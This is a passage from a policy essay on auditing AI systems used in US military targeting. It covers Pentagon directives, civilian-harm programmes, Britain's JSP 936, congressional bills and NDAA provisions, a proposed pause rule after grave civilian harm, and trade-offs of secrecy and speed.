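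Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment and gave priority to faster adoption of AI. The directive containing that requirement seems to still be in force. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cited its wording as the department's policy, and warned that federal law does not clearly require real human control. A commentator in Small Wars Journal (2026) said that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress.

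The civilian harm action plan of 2022 aimed to standardise reports of civilian harm and reduce the risk of misidentification, including from confirmation bias. Better reports would have given engineers better outcome labels, but the plan did not set rules for training models.

Most of the people who would produce those reports have gone. An inspector general found that the Pentagon had started shutting down its civilian harm reduction programme despite a legal requirement to maintain it, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly told the head of Central Command, which ran the American campaign in Iran, that as he understood it, the command's civilian harm team had gone from ten people to one (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). The Intercept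 (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeatedly dismissed concerns about civilian harm that House members raised with him in April.

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules for "dependable" AI, published in November 2024. The rules cover AI throughout defence, including software that does not count as a weapon, and require developers to manage and assure the data behind their systems. But the ministry applies the rules to itself, and they give outsiders no right to inspect the data.

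| Policy | Does it cover software that only advises? | What it requires of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Auditable data sources, for AI in weapons |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Yes | No known duty to audit |
| 2022 civilian harm action plan | Yes, as part of targeting | Nothing directly, but better records of harm |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Management and assurance within the ministry |

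### Bills before Congress

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI. Just Security's comparison of them includes several provisions that auditors could use.

| Bill | Sponsors | Provision most useful to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence AI |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Records of targeting decisions |
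| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Tests with a realistic civilian presence, and a store of incident records |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Testing throughout a system's life |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Proof that a system makes no more errors than trained operators |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects operators' skills |

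Under Slotkin's bill, one condition for waiving a ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment is proof that the system's error rate is no higher than that of humans. A model could meet this condition and still repeat every human error. If analysts wrongly mark 40 of 100 people as hostile and the model marks the same 40, its error rate is no higher than theirs. Testers would also need a standard other than the analysts' own labels, because the analysts would never appear wrong when judged against those labels.

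Parts of these proposals went into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1647 of the Senate version covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require testing in realistic conditions, training in how to question or override a system's output, and a repository of failures. It keeps Slotkin's ban but drops the waiver.

Section 1524 of the House version would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The revised policy would have to address auditability and traceability. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the extension would be a "big change". The extension would close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways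 identified, but making a system auditable does not ensure that anyone audits it.

The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that text with the version the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed. House and Senate negotiators still had to agree on a final version, so any of these sections could change or disappear.

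Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system might harm civilians, and few provisions require anyone to report such harm. Most of the reporting rules concern technical failures. If the software at Minab only displayed an old database entry, a repository of software failures might not have recorded the strike.

On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor, held a hearing on military AI. It had asked for ideas on how policymakers could keep military AI consistent with human rights. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of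 Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston.

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. This challenges the pending bills, most of which treat human judgment as the main safeguard. A reviewer who has learned the same mistakes as the model will approve many of those mistakes, however much legal authority he has.

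### A pause after grave harm

Brian Hudson proposed a stronger rule in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). He borrowed the idea from software companies that set an "error budget". If a service fails more often than the budget allows, its engineers stop releasing new features until they find and fix the cause.

If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, Hudson's rule would require the military to temporarily stop using the system in comparable missions, independent reviewers to examine the data and the approval process, and the government to publicly explain the system's part in the strike. The rule would not treat every civilian death as a crime or ban military AI. Hudson argues that it would reinforce the existing duty to suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. His rule would extend beyond that single attack to others that rely on the same software.

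An official outside the chain of command should decide whether the evidence is credible, and should accept evidence from journalists and aid groups. The American military has rejected some true reports of civilian harm. If it also made this decision, the strike at Barisha would not have led to a pause. The rule could even make the records worse, because a command that would lose its targeting software by admitting a mistake has a reason not to admit it.

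The term "comparable missions" also needs a definition. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Suspending the whole platform could therefore halt a campaign. A narrower pause could cover only the suspect part, such as target entries that nobody has rechecked for years, while crews keep using Maven to detect people near a target.

Even a well-designed stop rule would miss harm that nobody reports, so an armed force would still need to investigate random samples as well.

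### Who would do the auditing

Other proposals rely more on the military to check itself. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends regular certification for units that use decision-support systems, qualifying exams for operators involved in lethal operations, and a Responsible AI officer in each unit to document flaws and mistakes. It notes that militaries already use many models of combat that nobody has adequately validated, and warns that data about war is scarce and often skewed.

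Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and to have operators review every such target at each stage. They also want standards for buying software. A Pentagon team created under the 2026 defence law is due to develop a standard way to assess AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing in the meantime.

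According to Hudson, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended reviews after operations, and new tests or suspension if doubts arise about a system's reliability, safety or legality.

| Proposal | Who would check | What they would examine | What could stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | Responsible AI officers and testing experts | Performance figures and incident records | Commanders' limits on use, or a unit's failure to qualify |
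| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Operators, lawyers and buyers | Logs and the system's readable reasoning | A failed legal review or purchasing standard |
| ICRC | The armed force | Operations and new test results | Suspension when serious doubts arise |
| Hudson | Independent reviewers | Data and the approval process | Automatic suspension after grave harm |

Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have focused more on what reviewers should look for. Bruun and Bo's example of prepaid phone cards gives a weapons lawyer a specific bias to test for. A lawyer could run this test under any of the proposals in the table, but the example doesn't settle who can require it.

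A Responsible AI officer works beside the operators and so would notice problems early, but also works for the commander who wants the system running. The officer is unlikely to see the training data, which engineers may have assembled years earlier in another country. Independent reviewers would be freer to criticise but would arrive only after a disaster. An armed force could use both, and also give a permanent outside auditor the right to inspect the labels before the system enters service.

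### Secrecy

Auditors can examine a military's training data without publishing it. Militaries can object that the data would reveal informants, sensors and methods, and publishing it would be dangerous. But auditors could have security clearances, like the company staff in the Pentagon's reported plan to train language models on classified data, and would need to see only a sample.

Inspectors general already publish summaries of classified inquiries, as one did after the Kabul strike. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also has staff with security clearances. Either could check a few hundred labels in a secure room and publish the error rate without naming a source.

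Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order a command to switch off its software. The defence secretary can block some of their inquiries to protect operational plans or intelligence, but must give Congress the reasons. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and many other inspectors general in January 2025. Audits would be harder to stop if a law required them regularly and required the classified results to go straight to the congressional committees.

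Congress would also have to use the information. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that senior members of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, did not clearly understand how the military was using AI in Iran. These lawmakers can receive classified briefings, so secrecy from the public cannot explain their limited understanding.

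### Speed

The Pentagon sees speed as one of the main benefits of AI. In a court filing quoted by Just Security, its chief AI officer said that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes.

Most audits would not slow such a campaign, because auditors can check labels before a system enters service and investigate a sample of its recommendations later. A sample of 384 strikes would be less than 3% of the 13,500 strikes in Iran, and staff outside the targeting team could do the work.

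At the rate in the court filing, pausing for a day would delay 500 strikes. If 5% of those were mistakes, staff could try to catch 25 bad strikes, but 475 sound ones would be delayed too. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how urgent the targets are. A strike on a missile battery about to fire cannot wait, so a stop rule could exempt immediate self-defence. It could apply first to targets planned in advance, such as a building that has been on a target list for ten years, which can usually wait.

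Commanders could argue that even this is unrealistic in a war against a major power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the 2022 action plan describes itself as "scalable and relevant" to such a war, but nobody has tested that claim. At a higher pace, staff would have less time to check each target, so finding the model's mistakes beforehand would matter more.

### Adversaries that will not audit

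A model fielded sooner without an audit is not necessarily a better weapon. It may waste missiles on water containers, miss fighters who rarely use phones, or shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. An army that finds these faults can fix them before the enemy exploits them. A capable enemy may even have planted some of them, so an army facing one has more need to check where its data came from. An enemy that skips audits might still field new software sooner, which is a reason to keep audits quick.

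An audit will still sometimes delay a good system, and the enemy will gain from the delay. Under the law of war, a force must protect civilians even if its enemy does not, but commanders judge which precautions are feasible. They could make a stronger case that a particular check is too burdensome if they had first measured how often the system is wrong.
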